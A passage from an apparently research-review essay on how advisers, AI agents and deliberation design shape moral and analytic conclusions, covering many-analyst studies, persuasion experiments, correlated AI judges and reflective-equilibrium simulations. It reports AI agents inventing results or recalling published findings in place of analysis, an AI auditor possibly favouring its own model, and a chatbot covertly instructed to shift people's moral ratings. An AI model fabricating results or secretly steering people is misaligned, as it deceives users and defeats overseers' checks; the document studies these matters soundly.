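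The agents ran on four models, two of Anthropic's Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each model worked under five sets of instructions, which the paper calls personas:

- The neutral instructions asked for a rigorous analysis.
- The sceptical instructions added that the hypothesis was probably false.
- The hopeful instructions told the agent to expect confirmation while keeping to sound practice.
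- The confirmation-seeking instructions told the agent to search exhaustively for favourable specifications and present the most favourable defensible one as the main result.
- The strongest version added an order to keep this out of the report and to succeed by any means.

Each agent had to declare the hypothesis supported or not supported, with inconclusive results counting as not supported. The organisers collected 4,946 runs. In pilot runs some agents had invented results, and others had recalled the published football findings without analysing the data. A separate AI auditor therefore read the full record of every run, including the code and its output. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%.

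| Instructions | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|
| Sceptical | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Hopeful | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | 57% |

Agents with the strongest confirmation-seeking instructions declared the hypothesis supported far more often than agents with the sceptical ones. The gap was 34 percentage points for television news and 66 points for the coding tools. The audit narrowed the gaps but did not close them. (Bertran and colleagues do not say whether the two figures include the runs that failed.)

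Most of the gap comes from the two confirmation-seeking conditions. The sceptical and hopeful instructions gave fairly similar results, much as the football analysts' prior beliefs were only weakly related to their estimates. So the figures of 34 and 66 points mainly measure the effect of ordering a biased search. A user who only mentions a hunch would probably move the result much less.

### Why the experiment isolates the AI

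Borjas and Breznau could not settle whether ideology affected the immigration results, partly because nobody can assign a researcher an opinion about immigration. But an organiser can assign instructions to an AI agent and repeat the run many times, so any difference in the average result must come from the instructions or from chance. Repeated runs also show how much the results vary when nothing changes, which the immigration study could not measure.

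The choice of model also mattered. Given the same instructions, the four models often reached different verdicts on the football and coding data, though their verdicts were closer on television news. Models differ in training data, skill and tendencies, so swapping them doesn't show which feature is responsible.

Differences among the runs that passed the audit are also harder to interpret than differences among all runs. The audit removed more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs and about a fifth of the others, so the remaining groups differ in more than their instructions. The auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models under test. Only 18% of that model's runs failed the audit, the lowest rate of the four. It may have produced the best analyses, or the auditor may have been more likely to pass work that resembled its own.

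Bertran and colleagues also gave agents one human team's written method from the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the human team's, which suggests that a detailed method, or at least this one, leaves an analyst little room to change the answer.

### Advice from a chatbot that had no orders to persuade

When an AI system advises people, their reactions become part of the result. The danger is steering, which means moving people's conclusions, intentionally or not, in a direction set by the adviser rather than by their own considered reasons.

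*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested how far a chatbot's reasons explain its influence. The experiment ran in May 2023 with answers ChatGPT gave in December 2022, so the findings concern an early chatbot. Participants read a short transcript that advised for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Half of the transcripts gave reasons for the advice and half did not. Some named ChatGPT as the source and others attributed the same words to a "moral advisor". The analysis covers the 1,269 participants who could afterwards identify both the source and the advice.

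| Source named | Reasons given | Thought pushing was right, after advice for it | Thought pushing was right, after advice against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

Opposite advice moved the answer by 43 to 59 points, and neither the reasons nor the named source made a statistically significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that relieves them of a hard choice, and justify it to themselves afterwards. Another explanation is that the question already contains the main reason, five lives against one, so readers didn't need to be told it. Reasons might matter more in a case like the drug, where people need facts they don't have.

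Everyone in the experiment received advice, so it cannot show how far each recommendation moved people from the judgments they would have made alone. The experiment was also a single session of about five minutes, with no follow-up to check whether the judgments lasted.

In its original answers, ChatGPT recommended opposite actions in response to differently worded versions of one question. An organiser who tries each adviser only once in a rerun could therefore mistake this inconsistency for a difference between advisers.

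### Advisers built on one moral theory

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two advisers, both built from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, which judges acts by moral rules such as a ban on harming people, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall well-being. The study therefore tested consistently one-sided advice, which an ordinary chatbot may not give.

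Participants judged 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them the harm served a greater good, so the two theories disagreed. In the other ten it did not, so both theories rejected the act. This allows researchers to estimate two inclinations separately, by a method called process dissociation. Write U for the utilitarian inclination and D for the deontological one. The method assumes that a person rejects the harm with these probabilities:

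- when the theories agree: U + (1 − U)D
- when the theories disagree: (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second from the first gives U. Suppose someone rejects the harm in nine of the ten cases where the theories agree and five of the ten where they disagree. Then U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and D = 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. This person leans strongly towards rules but also cares about consequences, which a single count of answers would hide. (The calculation breaks down for someone who gives only utilitarian answers, because D becomes 0/0. Lyu and colleagues excluded such people.)

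In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with their assigned adviser before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged them all alone again. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, both in the direction of their advisers' theories. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73.

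Lyu and colleagues interpret this as deep internalisation with slight decay, but the decay in the first gap is about two fifths. Participants also saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have repeated answers they remembered.

The second experiment had 274 American participants, some of whom judged the dilemmas without an adviser. Compared with this group, people who had talked to the deontological adviser scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination, and people who had talked to the utilitarian adviser scored 0.67 higher on utilitarian inclination. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies that the advisers had not discussed, such as legal euthanasia and compulsory organ donation.

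Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological adviser, by strengthening that inclination, lowered agreement with ten of the 11 policies, and that the utilitarian adviser had no such effect on any of them. These estimates come from a mediation analysis, which multiplies the adviser's effect on inclinations by the link between inclinations and policy views. The researchers assigned advisers at random but could not assign inclinations, so the link between inclinations and policy views is only a correlation. The evidence that the advisers changed answers to the dilemmas is much stronger than the evidence that they changed political views.

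### A chatbot with secret orders

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports an experiment at a university in Hong Kong in which 53 people rated eight mildly immoral scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each scene, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the scene again. In four of the talks, the chatbot discussed the scene and was explicitly instructed to change the person's rating without revealing the direction. It tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs.

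Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating for scenes on which the chatbot argued for leniency fell from 7.48 before the talk to 6.98 after it and 6.81 two weeks later. Only 26 people had an initial rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness and also gave all the later ratings. Their average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. The researchers describe the effect as strengthening over time, but neither average changed significantly in the two weeks after the talk.

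The chatbot's instructions also make the lasting effect harder to measure. It was told to push high ratings down and low ratings up, towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The researchers checked for this drift using scenes that participants had rated above 5 but had not discussed. Ratings of those scenes did not change during the session, so the immediate effect looks real. But they fell significantly over the next two weeks, so some of the later change from the first rating would probably have happened without persuasion.

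Participants found the persuading chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one, and the researchers infer that nobody noticed the manipulation. That evidence is indirect, because people can suspect an adviser's motives and still find it likeable. The neutral conversations were about different topics, so the study cannot show how much a balanced discussion of the same scenes would have changed the ratings.

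### Which adviser people choose

Outside an experiment, people can choose their adviser. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people in the United States and Britain to choose among three AI advisers in eight everyday dilemmas, after a questionnaire measured each person's values. For example, someone who cared more about kindness than achievement might face a choice between attending a friend's party and preparing for work. One adviser would recommend the party because it shows care for the friend. Another would recommend it because it builds a good reputation. The third would recommend staying at home because a caring friend should not become overextended.

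In 40% of cases, participants picked the adviser that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite decision. They picked the adviser that matched both their values and their decision in 31% of cases, and the one that matched only their decision in 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative view expressed in terms they already accept.

The result may have a simpler explanation. Park and colleagues inferred each person's "own" decision from the questionnaire and did not ask what the person would do. Someone who values kindness may still want to stay at home and work, and may like an adviser that calls that choice kind. The study also measured which adviser people preferred, not whether the advice changed their minds.

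When participants considered using the same advisers in other situations, they no longer preferred the one that shared only their reasons. The share who declined to use any adviser ranged from 12% when they would only consult it to 38% when it would act for them.

If panels in the drug case could choose their own adviser, a panel that cares about fairness might therefore choose one that argues in terms of fairness, whichever patients that adviser favours. Two such advisers could lead similar panels to opposite verdicts, and each panel would feel understood by its adviser.

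### An AI mediator and an AI teammate

People decided alone in these experiments, whereas members of a panel talk to each other. The best-known AI system for group deliberation is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question, and the system drafted a statement that it predicted they would all support. The members criticised the draft and the system revised it. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those written by human mediators. The study compared only one AI mediator with people, so it does not show whether a different AI mediator would have led the same groups to another statement.

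The experiment in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* comes closer to replacing the AI. In it, 93 groups discussed for ten minutes how a self-driving car should behave when a crash is unavoidable. Some groups had three students. The others had two students and an AI posing as a third, with a persona that either sought consensus or questioned what people said. Fewer than three in ten participants detected the AI.

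As the first section reported, few people changed their decision, but the discussions did change. About 86% of people's claims came with reasons or qualifications when the AI was supportive, compared with 77% when it was contrarian and 76% in the all-student groups. These results contrast sharply with those for the one-sided advisers, but this experiment differed in that its personas varied the AI's manner more than its moral position, the discussion was short, and each participant also had another person to listen to.

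### Nine judges, two votes

Consulting several advisers gives only weak protection against the bias of any one of them if they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that nine AI judges are worth about two independent votes. The nine models, from seven companies, answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people.

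The number of effective votes depends on the average correlation between the judges' errors. For k judges with an average correlation ρ, it is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges count as nine independent judges if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), and as one if they always err together (ρ = 1). Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

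All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. Independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators provided four to six effective votes, assuming the annotators are interchangeable.

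In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses to a prompt was better, and checked their choices against trusted answers. Using models from different companies helped little, since the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. Newer models did no better on this measure. The table covers the same 400 pairs of responses for every group of judges.

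| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The five small models and six leading ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models from different companies were each wrong only about 8% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. When one of them is wrong, any given one of the others is therefore also wrong about 60% of the time (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). The small models rarely shared the leading models' errors, so adding them raised the number of effective votes. The mixed group was still slightly less accurate than the three best models, so independence alone does not make a panel of judges more accurate.

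It is uncertain why models make similar errors. They may learn from overlapping data, go through similar later training and inherit the same blind spots. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models further training with a common method that rewards preferred answers, and the models' errors became slightly less alike. That method is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Counting correlated votes as independent also makes weak evidence look strong. Ten judges who each assess the same 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes on only 100 cases. In repeated samples from one set of questions, a test that treated every vote as independent gave a significant result 79% of the time, while a test that treated each pair as one observation did so 52% of the time.

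The same formula applies to the 36-panel design for the drug, which has 12 panels per adviser. If the verdicts of panels with the same adviser have a correlation of 0.2 and the advisers are independent of one another, the 36 verdicts are equivalent to 36/(1 + 11 × 0.2), or about 11, independent ones. Twelve advisers with three panels each would raise the figure to about 26 under the same assumptions, but the judge studies make the advisers' independence doubtful.

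Those studies could count errors because they had an answer key. An organiser can do the same for the factual part of the drug case by asking each adviser about survival rates and side effects before the panels meet and checking which mistakes they share. There is no answer key for how much a patient's age should matter. If all three advisers favour younger patients, they may share a good reason or a bias from their training, and adding a fourth model would probably not show which. Running panels with a human expert, or with no adviser, would be a better check.

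## Mapping the choices inside a moral argument

The projects described so far varied the people, the wording or the adviser, but did not map the reasoning. A multiverse analysis of a moral argument would list the points where it could go another way and follow each option to a conclusion. Two groups have tried something close to this. One built an AI system that draws a tree of the choices behind an answer, and the other turned a standard method of moral philosophy into a computer program.

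### Three forks on the way to an answer

In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) begin by criticizing chatbots for replacing a question with an easier one without telling the reader. For example, a chatbot asked whether we should fear death may reply that the fear is natural but not useful, which only answers whether fearing death is useful.

Their system shows such choices as forks, each with a question and several options. In simplified form, a reader might meet these three:

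1. How should we approach the question? One option is to ask whether death takes something valuable from the person who dies. Another is to begin with what it is like to live knowing that we will die. A third is to analyse what "fear" and "death" mean.
2. If death takes something away, what is it? One option counts all the experience the person would otherwise have had. A narrower option might count only the plans that death interrupts.
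3. Does the argument survive a thought experiment? If not existing after death harms us, it seems that not existing before birth should have harmed us too. A reader who sees no difference between the two has a reason to doubt that death is a loss.

The path through deprivation can end in the answer that fear of death is justified, since death deprives us of all the life we could still have had. A path that starts from the experience of mortality can end in the answer that death gives life its urgency and meaning, so fearing it is a misunderstanding. The trees for philosophical questions average 60 forks and 140 answers.

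Three AI agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce each tree. The first writes it, the second checks it, and the third repairs what fails. Behind every option is an instruction, hidden from the reader, for taking the argument one step further. The six checks ask whether:

- each instruction has one clear result
- each option tells the reader everything that its instruction does
- the options at a fork differ from one another
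- no option contradicts an earlier choice
- no reasonable option is missing
- each question follows naturally from the choices before it

The checking model looks for missing options by trying to generate a plausible one that is not on the list. If it succeeds, the repair agent adds the option. Repairs can cause new problems, because tightening a vague instruction may make it do more than its option specifies.

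What counts as clear or reasonable depends on the field, so Ye and colleagues talked repeatedly with a philosophy professor, an AI alignment researcher and a poet, and turned each expert's intuitions into written principles and a worked example. After several rounds of revision, the checks matched the expert's verdict on 91% of held-out test cases.

Readers of the finished tree can choose an option and see which answers remain reachable, or pick an answer and see the choices that lead to it. Someone who likes two answers can trace both back to the choice that separates them.

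### What 15 students did with the trees

Ye and colleagues tested the system on 15 students at their own institution, five each in philosophy, alignment and poetry. The philosophy students spent up to 20 minutes with ChatGPT and wrote a short essay, then spent up to 20 minutes with a tree and revised it. The alignment students described how an AI assistant should answer a controversial request, once after ranking four sample answers and again after judging paths through a tree. The poetry students gathered material for a poem from ChatGPT and then from a tree.

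| Field | What changed after the tree |
|---|---|
| Philosophy | One student reversed the essay's answer, one separated several readings of the question, two changed a definition or a conclusion, and one added open questions |
| AI alignment | Two changed their ideal answer, two kept a refusal but added a reason or an offer of help, and one added three factors to consider |
| Poetry | Four said they had learned something about poetry, which none had said after using ChatGPT |

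The student who wrote about death kept the same answer and remained completely certain of it. But the revised essay separated the question of whether the fear of death improves our lives from the question of whether it is rational. Separating questions in this way would have helped the red-card teams, since many of them had answered different questions without noticing.

The study is weak evidence that the tree caused the changes. Everyone used it after working on the same topic without it, and no group repeated the first method instead. Nobody judged whether the revised essays were better, so the student who reversed an answer may have corrected a mistake or made one. Each question also had only one tree, so nobody knows whether a second run of the system would have found the same forks.

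A tree can also steer its readers. One philosophy student worried about "abdicating my inquiry to the structure" but found the tree very helpful in the end.

### Adjusting judgments and principles to each other

The second attempt starts from reflective equilibrium, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman and that John Rawls named. In *Reflective equilibrium*, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe a person who starts with views on some theme, tries to systematise them in a few principles, and adjusts the views and principles to each other until they fit. The views can be general or about particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as saying that people have considered judgments at all levels of generality.

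The same three philosophers had earlier written the method as a program in Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*. The program needs a fixed pool of sentences, the logical links between them, and an agent's starting commitments, which are the sentences the agent accepts. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same pool, and the sentences in it are its principles. Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, assess the agent's position:

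- Account (A) is high if the theory implies the agent's commitments and little else.
- Systematicity (S) is high if few principles imply many sentences.
- Faithfulness (F) is high if the agent has kept most of the starting commitments.

The overall score is a weighted average of the three:

Z = α_A·A + α_S·S + α_F·F

The weights α_A, α_S and α_F add up to 1. The program first finds the theory that gives the highest score with the current commitments, then the commitments that give the highest score with that theory. It repeats both steps until nothing changes, and breaks ties at random. The score never falls and the number of possible positions is finite, so the process always ends.

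### One resident with two possible endings

One of Beisbart and colleagues' examples has seven abstract sentences. Invented claims about the drug case can replace them while keeping the same logical links. Two of the sentences are general principles, and the table shows what each implies about the other five.

| Sentence | "Whoever would gain the most years comes first" | "A lottery among all patients decides" |
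|---|---|---|
| Doctors must estimate how many years each patient would gain | Implies it | Leaves it open |
| A patient who would gain forty years comes before one who would gain ten | Implies it | Contradicts it |
| Wealth must not count | Implies it | Implies it |
| Patients who would gain ten and twelve years should draw lots | Contradicts it | Implies it |
| Patients who would gain the same number of years should draw lots | Leaves it open | Implies it |

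A resident starts by accepting all five sentences in the first column but neither principle. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

1. The best first theory combines the lottery with the sentence about estimating years, and scores 0.970. The principle of most years first, combined with the last sentence, scores exactly the same, so the program picks one of them at random. Suppose it picks the lottery.
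2. The resident brings the commitments into line with the theory, which means giving up the view that forty years come before ten. The score rises to 0.987.
3. The lottery alone is a simpler theory, so the sentence about estimating years drops out of it (0.991).
4. The resident stops accepting that sentence too (0.992), and nothing changes after that.

If the random choice had gone the other way, the resident would have ended up believing that the patient with the most years to gain always comes first, also with a score of 0.992. A random choice can therefore lead the same person, with the same starting opinions, to support either lotteries or maximising years.

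The weights also affect the outcome. If systematicity and faithfulness swap weights, the resident keeps all five opinions and still adopts the lottery principle (or its rival), even though that principle contradicts one of them. Critics have called reflective equilibrium too conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues reply that whether it is depends on the weight given to faithfulness.

### How often simulated agents converge

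In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) ran the program on 13,000 randomly generated sets of logical links between seven sentences. For each set he created two agents with different random commitments, 26,000 in total. He counted only full equilibria, in which the position has the highest possible score and the theory implies exactly what the agent accepts.

| Measure | Result |
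|---|---|
| Agents that reached a full equilibrium | 13,621 of 26,000 (52%) |
| Of these, agents with only one possible full equilibrium | 10,440 (77%) |
| Pairs with one full equilibrium each that reached the same one | 648 of 2,444 (27%) |

Freivogel also checked whether two agents could combine their commitments without contradiction. This was possible for only 7% of the pairs of starting positions and 31% of the pairs of final positions, so the method brought agents closer together but left most pairs incompatible.

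The 27% figure comes from less than a fifth of the 13,000 pairs, because in the rest at least one agent had either no full equilibrium or more than one. It is hard to say what the figure means for people. Random agents start further apart than most residents of one town would, which makes convergence look rarer than it would be among those residents. But real moral questions involve far more than seven sentences, and Freivogel expects the larger number to produce more endings.

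When systematicity had a weight of 0.55, 34% of pairs reached the same equilibrium, compared with 15% when it had a weight of 0.10. Freivogel concludes that the search for simple theories produces much of the agreement. All his agents shared a preference for simplicity, so some of their convergence may reflect that common taste rather than the merits of the conclusion. Similarly, the OpenAI agents in the finance study all measured volume in nearly the same way.

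He also tested the charge that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. For each of 30 sets of links, he started the program from every possible set of commitments. Typically, 870 starting positions led to only 22 different full equilibria, so the method rules out most combinations of views. But in all 30 cases, every sentence appeared in at least one equilibrium and its negation in another, so the method did not rule out any individual claim.

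A rival simulation, in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023), produced even less agreement. Ten agents consider cases one at a time. Each agent's principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which sets how much another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. When an intuition about a case conflicts with the principle, the agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the central case or change the tolerance.

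Agents that started with different principles ended up in almost as many equilibria as there were agents. Those that started with the same principle also diverged, and more so when they had more intuitions, because they could resolve each conflict differently. The group came close to a single equilibrium only when the agents also shared their habits for resolving conflicts, their ranking of which features matter, the number of their intuitions and the order of the cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider that much similarity unrealistic for people. However, their agents never talked to one another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that conversation would help agents converge.

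Whether such failures to converge mean that a moral question has no single answer is a separate problem.

### A list that is never complete

The columns of a data set limit what an analyst can do with it, but nothing similar limits a moral argument. Ye and colleagues note that philosophers disagree even about which clarifying question to ask first about death. Baumgaertner and Lassiter point out that people can always think up new cases.

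One missing option can change the result. The resident in the drug example reasonably held that large differences in years matter and small ones don't, but no principle in the pool expressed this view. Suppose someone adds the principle "The patient who would gain more years comes first if the gap exceeds five years, and otherwise patients draw lots." It implies all five of the resident's starting opinions. The program now adopts it, and the score reaches the maximum of 1. The earlier result came from a gap in the pool, though it seemed to show that the resident's opinions didn't fit together.

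Lists of statistical choices also have gaps, as ForkSCOPE showed for the football data, and researchers still learn from them. A partial list can show that a conclusion depends on a particular choice, but not that it holds under every possible choice. Ye and colleagues' check for missing options helps, but the same model writes the tree and checks it, so it may miss the same options both times. People with opposing views should therefore add options as well.

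Options can also overlap. "Age should count a little" and "age should break ties" may be two views or one, depending on what "a little" means. Ye and colleagues test for overlap by seeing whether the checking model can match each option to its own instruction. They regard overlap as a waste of the reader's attention, not an error, which is fair if someone is reading one path at a time. But it becomes an error when someone counts paths, because near-copies inflate the count, as they do in a statistical multiverse. An organiser can avoid this by not counting paths and, where possible, by replacing vague options with a number. For example, the five-year gap in the added principle could be two years or twenty, and the organiser could look for the value at which the verdict changes.

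### Whose list, and whose weights

Deciding what goes on the list is itself a moral judgment. Ye and colleagues built their alignment trees around the tension between giving people what they ask for and preventing harm. For someone who thinks honesty matters most, the early forks are about something else. The study's philosophy expert remarked that philosophers mostly argue about which questions are worth asking and which inferences are legitimate, rather than which path to take through a tree. The expert settles both of those matters before the tree exists.

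A similar dispute concerns the judgments that enter a reflective equilibrium. Rawls wanted to filter them first, while *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that the method is more plausible without any filter, even one as weak as his. Dropping the filter lets in more people's views, but someone must still decide which sentences to consider.

A public list at least gives critics something to correct, unlike a chatbot's single answer. Ye and colleagues suggest that one tree could express several experts' ideas of good reasoning as different decisions. An organiser could also ask two experts who disagree to calibrate separate trees, then look for forks the trees share.

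A tree with 140 answers still does not show which answers are better supported. The equilibrium program does rank positions, but only after someone has set the weights. According to Beisbart and colleagues, the method itself could require certain weights, the weights could depend on the topic, or each person could choose their own. They concede that letting each person choose could make the results look arbitrary.

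An organiser may not need to choose one set of weights. Beisbart and colleagues proved that if two sets of weights give the same best positions, so does every mixture of the two. The organiser can therefore test a few very different sets and, where the results match, know that every mixture of them gives the same result. Freivogel similarly proposes reporting each equilibrium together with the starting commitments, logical links and weights that produced it. A reader who rejects those weights would then know that the conclusion may not apply to them.

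The amount of computation is a practical obstacle. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) compares four versions of the program. It mentions a philosopher's 25-sentence reconstruction of a famous article on the trolley problem. An agent can accept, reject or ignore each sentence, which gives 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, sets of commitments to compare at every step. Versions that change one sentence at a time avoid comparing them all, but they found the best position less often as the number of sentences grew, and no version was best overall.

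A health service could use a much smaller map, with perhaps eight choice points written by people on both sides of the age question. Each resident would record their choices before the vote. If one panel favours younger patients and another does not, the organiser could see if the panels disagreed about counting years of life at all, or only about how large the gap in years must be.

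## Rerunning a deliberation when people cannot be reset

A health service that wanted to rerun the drug weekend could copy most of its method from many-analyst studies. But a weekend of arguing about age and medicine changes the residents, so the organiser can't start again with them as they were on Friday evening, the way thirty teams can each start with the same data set.

### What corresponds to what

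| Many-analyst study | Rerun of a deliberation | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| The data set | The written case, with its question, survival figures and descriptions of patients | Residents and advisers add facts and experiences that are not in the file |
| The analyst | A panel with its adviser | The panel's opinions are also what the organiser is studying |
| A fork | The order of topics, the voting rule, the adviser's instructions, a turn in the argument | Nobody can list all the options |
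| The estimate | The vote, or the average of the residents' ratings | A vote hides how close the panel was to the opposite verdict |
| The estimand | What the town's residents would conclude after careful thought | The deliberation helps to create the conclusion |

The last row is the hardest to match. The football analysts wanted to learn something about referees, and their analysis did not affect the match records. The health service wants to know what residents think after careful deliberation. Only the residents can answer that, and they are also the authority on whether the answer is right.

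This limits which results an organiser can discard. When seven brain-scan teams produced maps that were the opposite of the other teams' maps, the organisers could look for a mistake in the seven teams' models. The organiser of a rerun can likewise point out that a panel has misread a survival table. But if a panel gives age less weight than other panels do, the organiser has no correct weight to check it against.

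The adviser fits the template better than the residents do, because an organiser can restart it with no memory of earlier panels.

### Why the same people cannot start again

Suppose each resident rates, from 0 to 100, how strongly the service should favour younger patients. After a weekend with one adviser, a panel averages 65. Six weeks later the same residents spend a weekend with a second adviser and average 62. Fresh residents who met only the second adviser might have averaged 45. The returning residents remember the first adviser's figures and have defended their positions in front of eleven neighbours, so their second ratings reflect memory and commitment as well as the second adviser's effect. The three-point gap could therefore understate how much the advisers differ.

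Waiting longer may not solve this. *Can deliberation have lasting effects* reports that people who spent a weekend discussing five national issues still differed from a control group about a year later, both in how they intended to vote and in how they had voted. The article attributes this to greater political engagement, which may outlast any particular opinion, but the finding gives little reason to trust that the effects of a deliberation will fade within a few months.

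Online teams can be partly reset. In *Did It Have To End This Way?*, Whiting, Blaising and colleagues (2019) brought the same team back together without its members realising that they had met before. They recorded whether each team "fractured", meaning that half its members privately said they would not work with it again. Reconvened teams changed their outcome as often as chance would predict on a creative task, but rarely on a task that involved conflict or one that tested reasoning. A dispute about the drug probably resembles the conflict task more, so who sits on a panel may matter more than how its first hour goes, although the study measured willingness to work together again rather than verdicts.

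*Can We Just Start Over Again?*, by Whiting and Bernstein, presents a technique that uses pseudonyms to compare one group across several fresh starts. The pseudonyms hide who the other members are, but a resident who argued about the drug last month will still recognise the drug.

In *Parallel Worlds*, Whiting, Gao and colleagues (2020) had teams meet several times under new pseudonyms and then continue from the meeting that had gone best. This made the teams more viable. On a moral question, continuing from the favourite of several runs would be like applying to ethics committees until one approved.

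### Eight copies of a music market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) faced a similar problem with hit songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. A song becomes a hit only once, so nobody can observe whether it would have done as well if its first few listeners had chosen differently. The researchers created several separate copies of one market and filled each with different people.

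Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website with 48 unknown songs by unknown bands and attracted 14,341 participants, mostly from a site for teenagers. Participants could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The website assigned this second group at random to eight "worlds", each of which started with zero downloads and counted only its own members' choices.

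Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random positions. In the second, they appeared in one column with the most popular at the top, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

To measure unpredictability, they compared each song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds and averaged the differences. For example, if a song gets 2%, 4% and 9% of downloads in three worlds, the differences are 2, 5 and 7 points, and the average is 4.7. Some difference would arise even without social influence, because the worlds contain different people. To measure this baseline, they randomly split the participants who had seen no download counts into two groups, compared the groups in the same way, and repeated this 1,000 times.

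In both experiments, the worlds differed by more than this baseline, and by a wider margin in the second. In all eight worlds, downloads were also more concentrated on a few songs than they were among people who had chosen independently. Quality still mattered, since the songs most popular among independent listeners rarely did badly and the least popular rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

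Salganik and colleagues add that people who see more of each other's choices seem to agree more, so success looks predictable in retrospect. Similarly, a resident on a single panel sees her neighbours reach one view and has no other run of the panel to compare it with.

In a rerun, each panel starts with the same materials and hears nothing from the other panels. The baseline would come from residents who talk to the adviser but never meet one another. The organiser sorts them at random, on paper, into groups of twelve and compares the groups' averages. These groups must be as large as the panels, because smaller groups differ more by chance. Suppose three real panels average 50, 62 and 70, so they differ by 13 on average, while the paper groups differ by about 7. Chance differences in who was recruited would then explain only about half of the typical gap, and the discussions probably produced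 much of the rest.

One weakness of the comparison is the number of participants. Thousands of people could take part in the music market by clicking on songs, but a panel takes up a whole weekend, so an organiser will have far fewer people to work with.

### Fresh panels, returning panels and skipped questionnaires

The cleanest design uses fresh panels. The organiser recruits all the residents, then randomly assigns them to panels and the panels to advisers. Any difference between the advisers' panels must then come from the advisers or from chance. This shows how two advisers differ across many panels, but not what one particular panel would have decided with the other adviser. The design also needs many panels, because each provides only one result.

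In a crossover design, every panel meets both advisers, half in one order and half in the other. Each panel is compared with itself, so whatever makes one panel stricter than another cancels out. If panel averages have a standard deviation of 12 points and a panel's two results have a correlation of 0.8, 24 panels could detect a difference between advisers of about 4 points, compared with about 14 if each panel met only one adviser.

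But part of that correlation may come from residents repeating themselves, and the first adviser's influence may carry over into the second weekend. Suppose one adviser raises a panel's average from 50 to 60, the other leaves it at 50, and half of any rise persists. Panels that meet the persuasive adviser first score 60 and then 55, while the others score 50 and then 60. The differences between the two advisers are 5 and 10 points, so the organiser would average them and estimate an effect of 7.5 points when the true effect is 10.

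*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports a related experiment run during a Deliberative Poll, which surveys a random sample of the public before and after balanced briefings and discussion. The poll brought together 133 people around New Haven, Connecticut, in 2002. Eight small groups discussed the local airport on Saturday morning and the sharing of property-tax revenue between towns in the afternoon. Another eight discussed them in reverse order. Participants answered the same questions before the weekend, after the first session and at the end.

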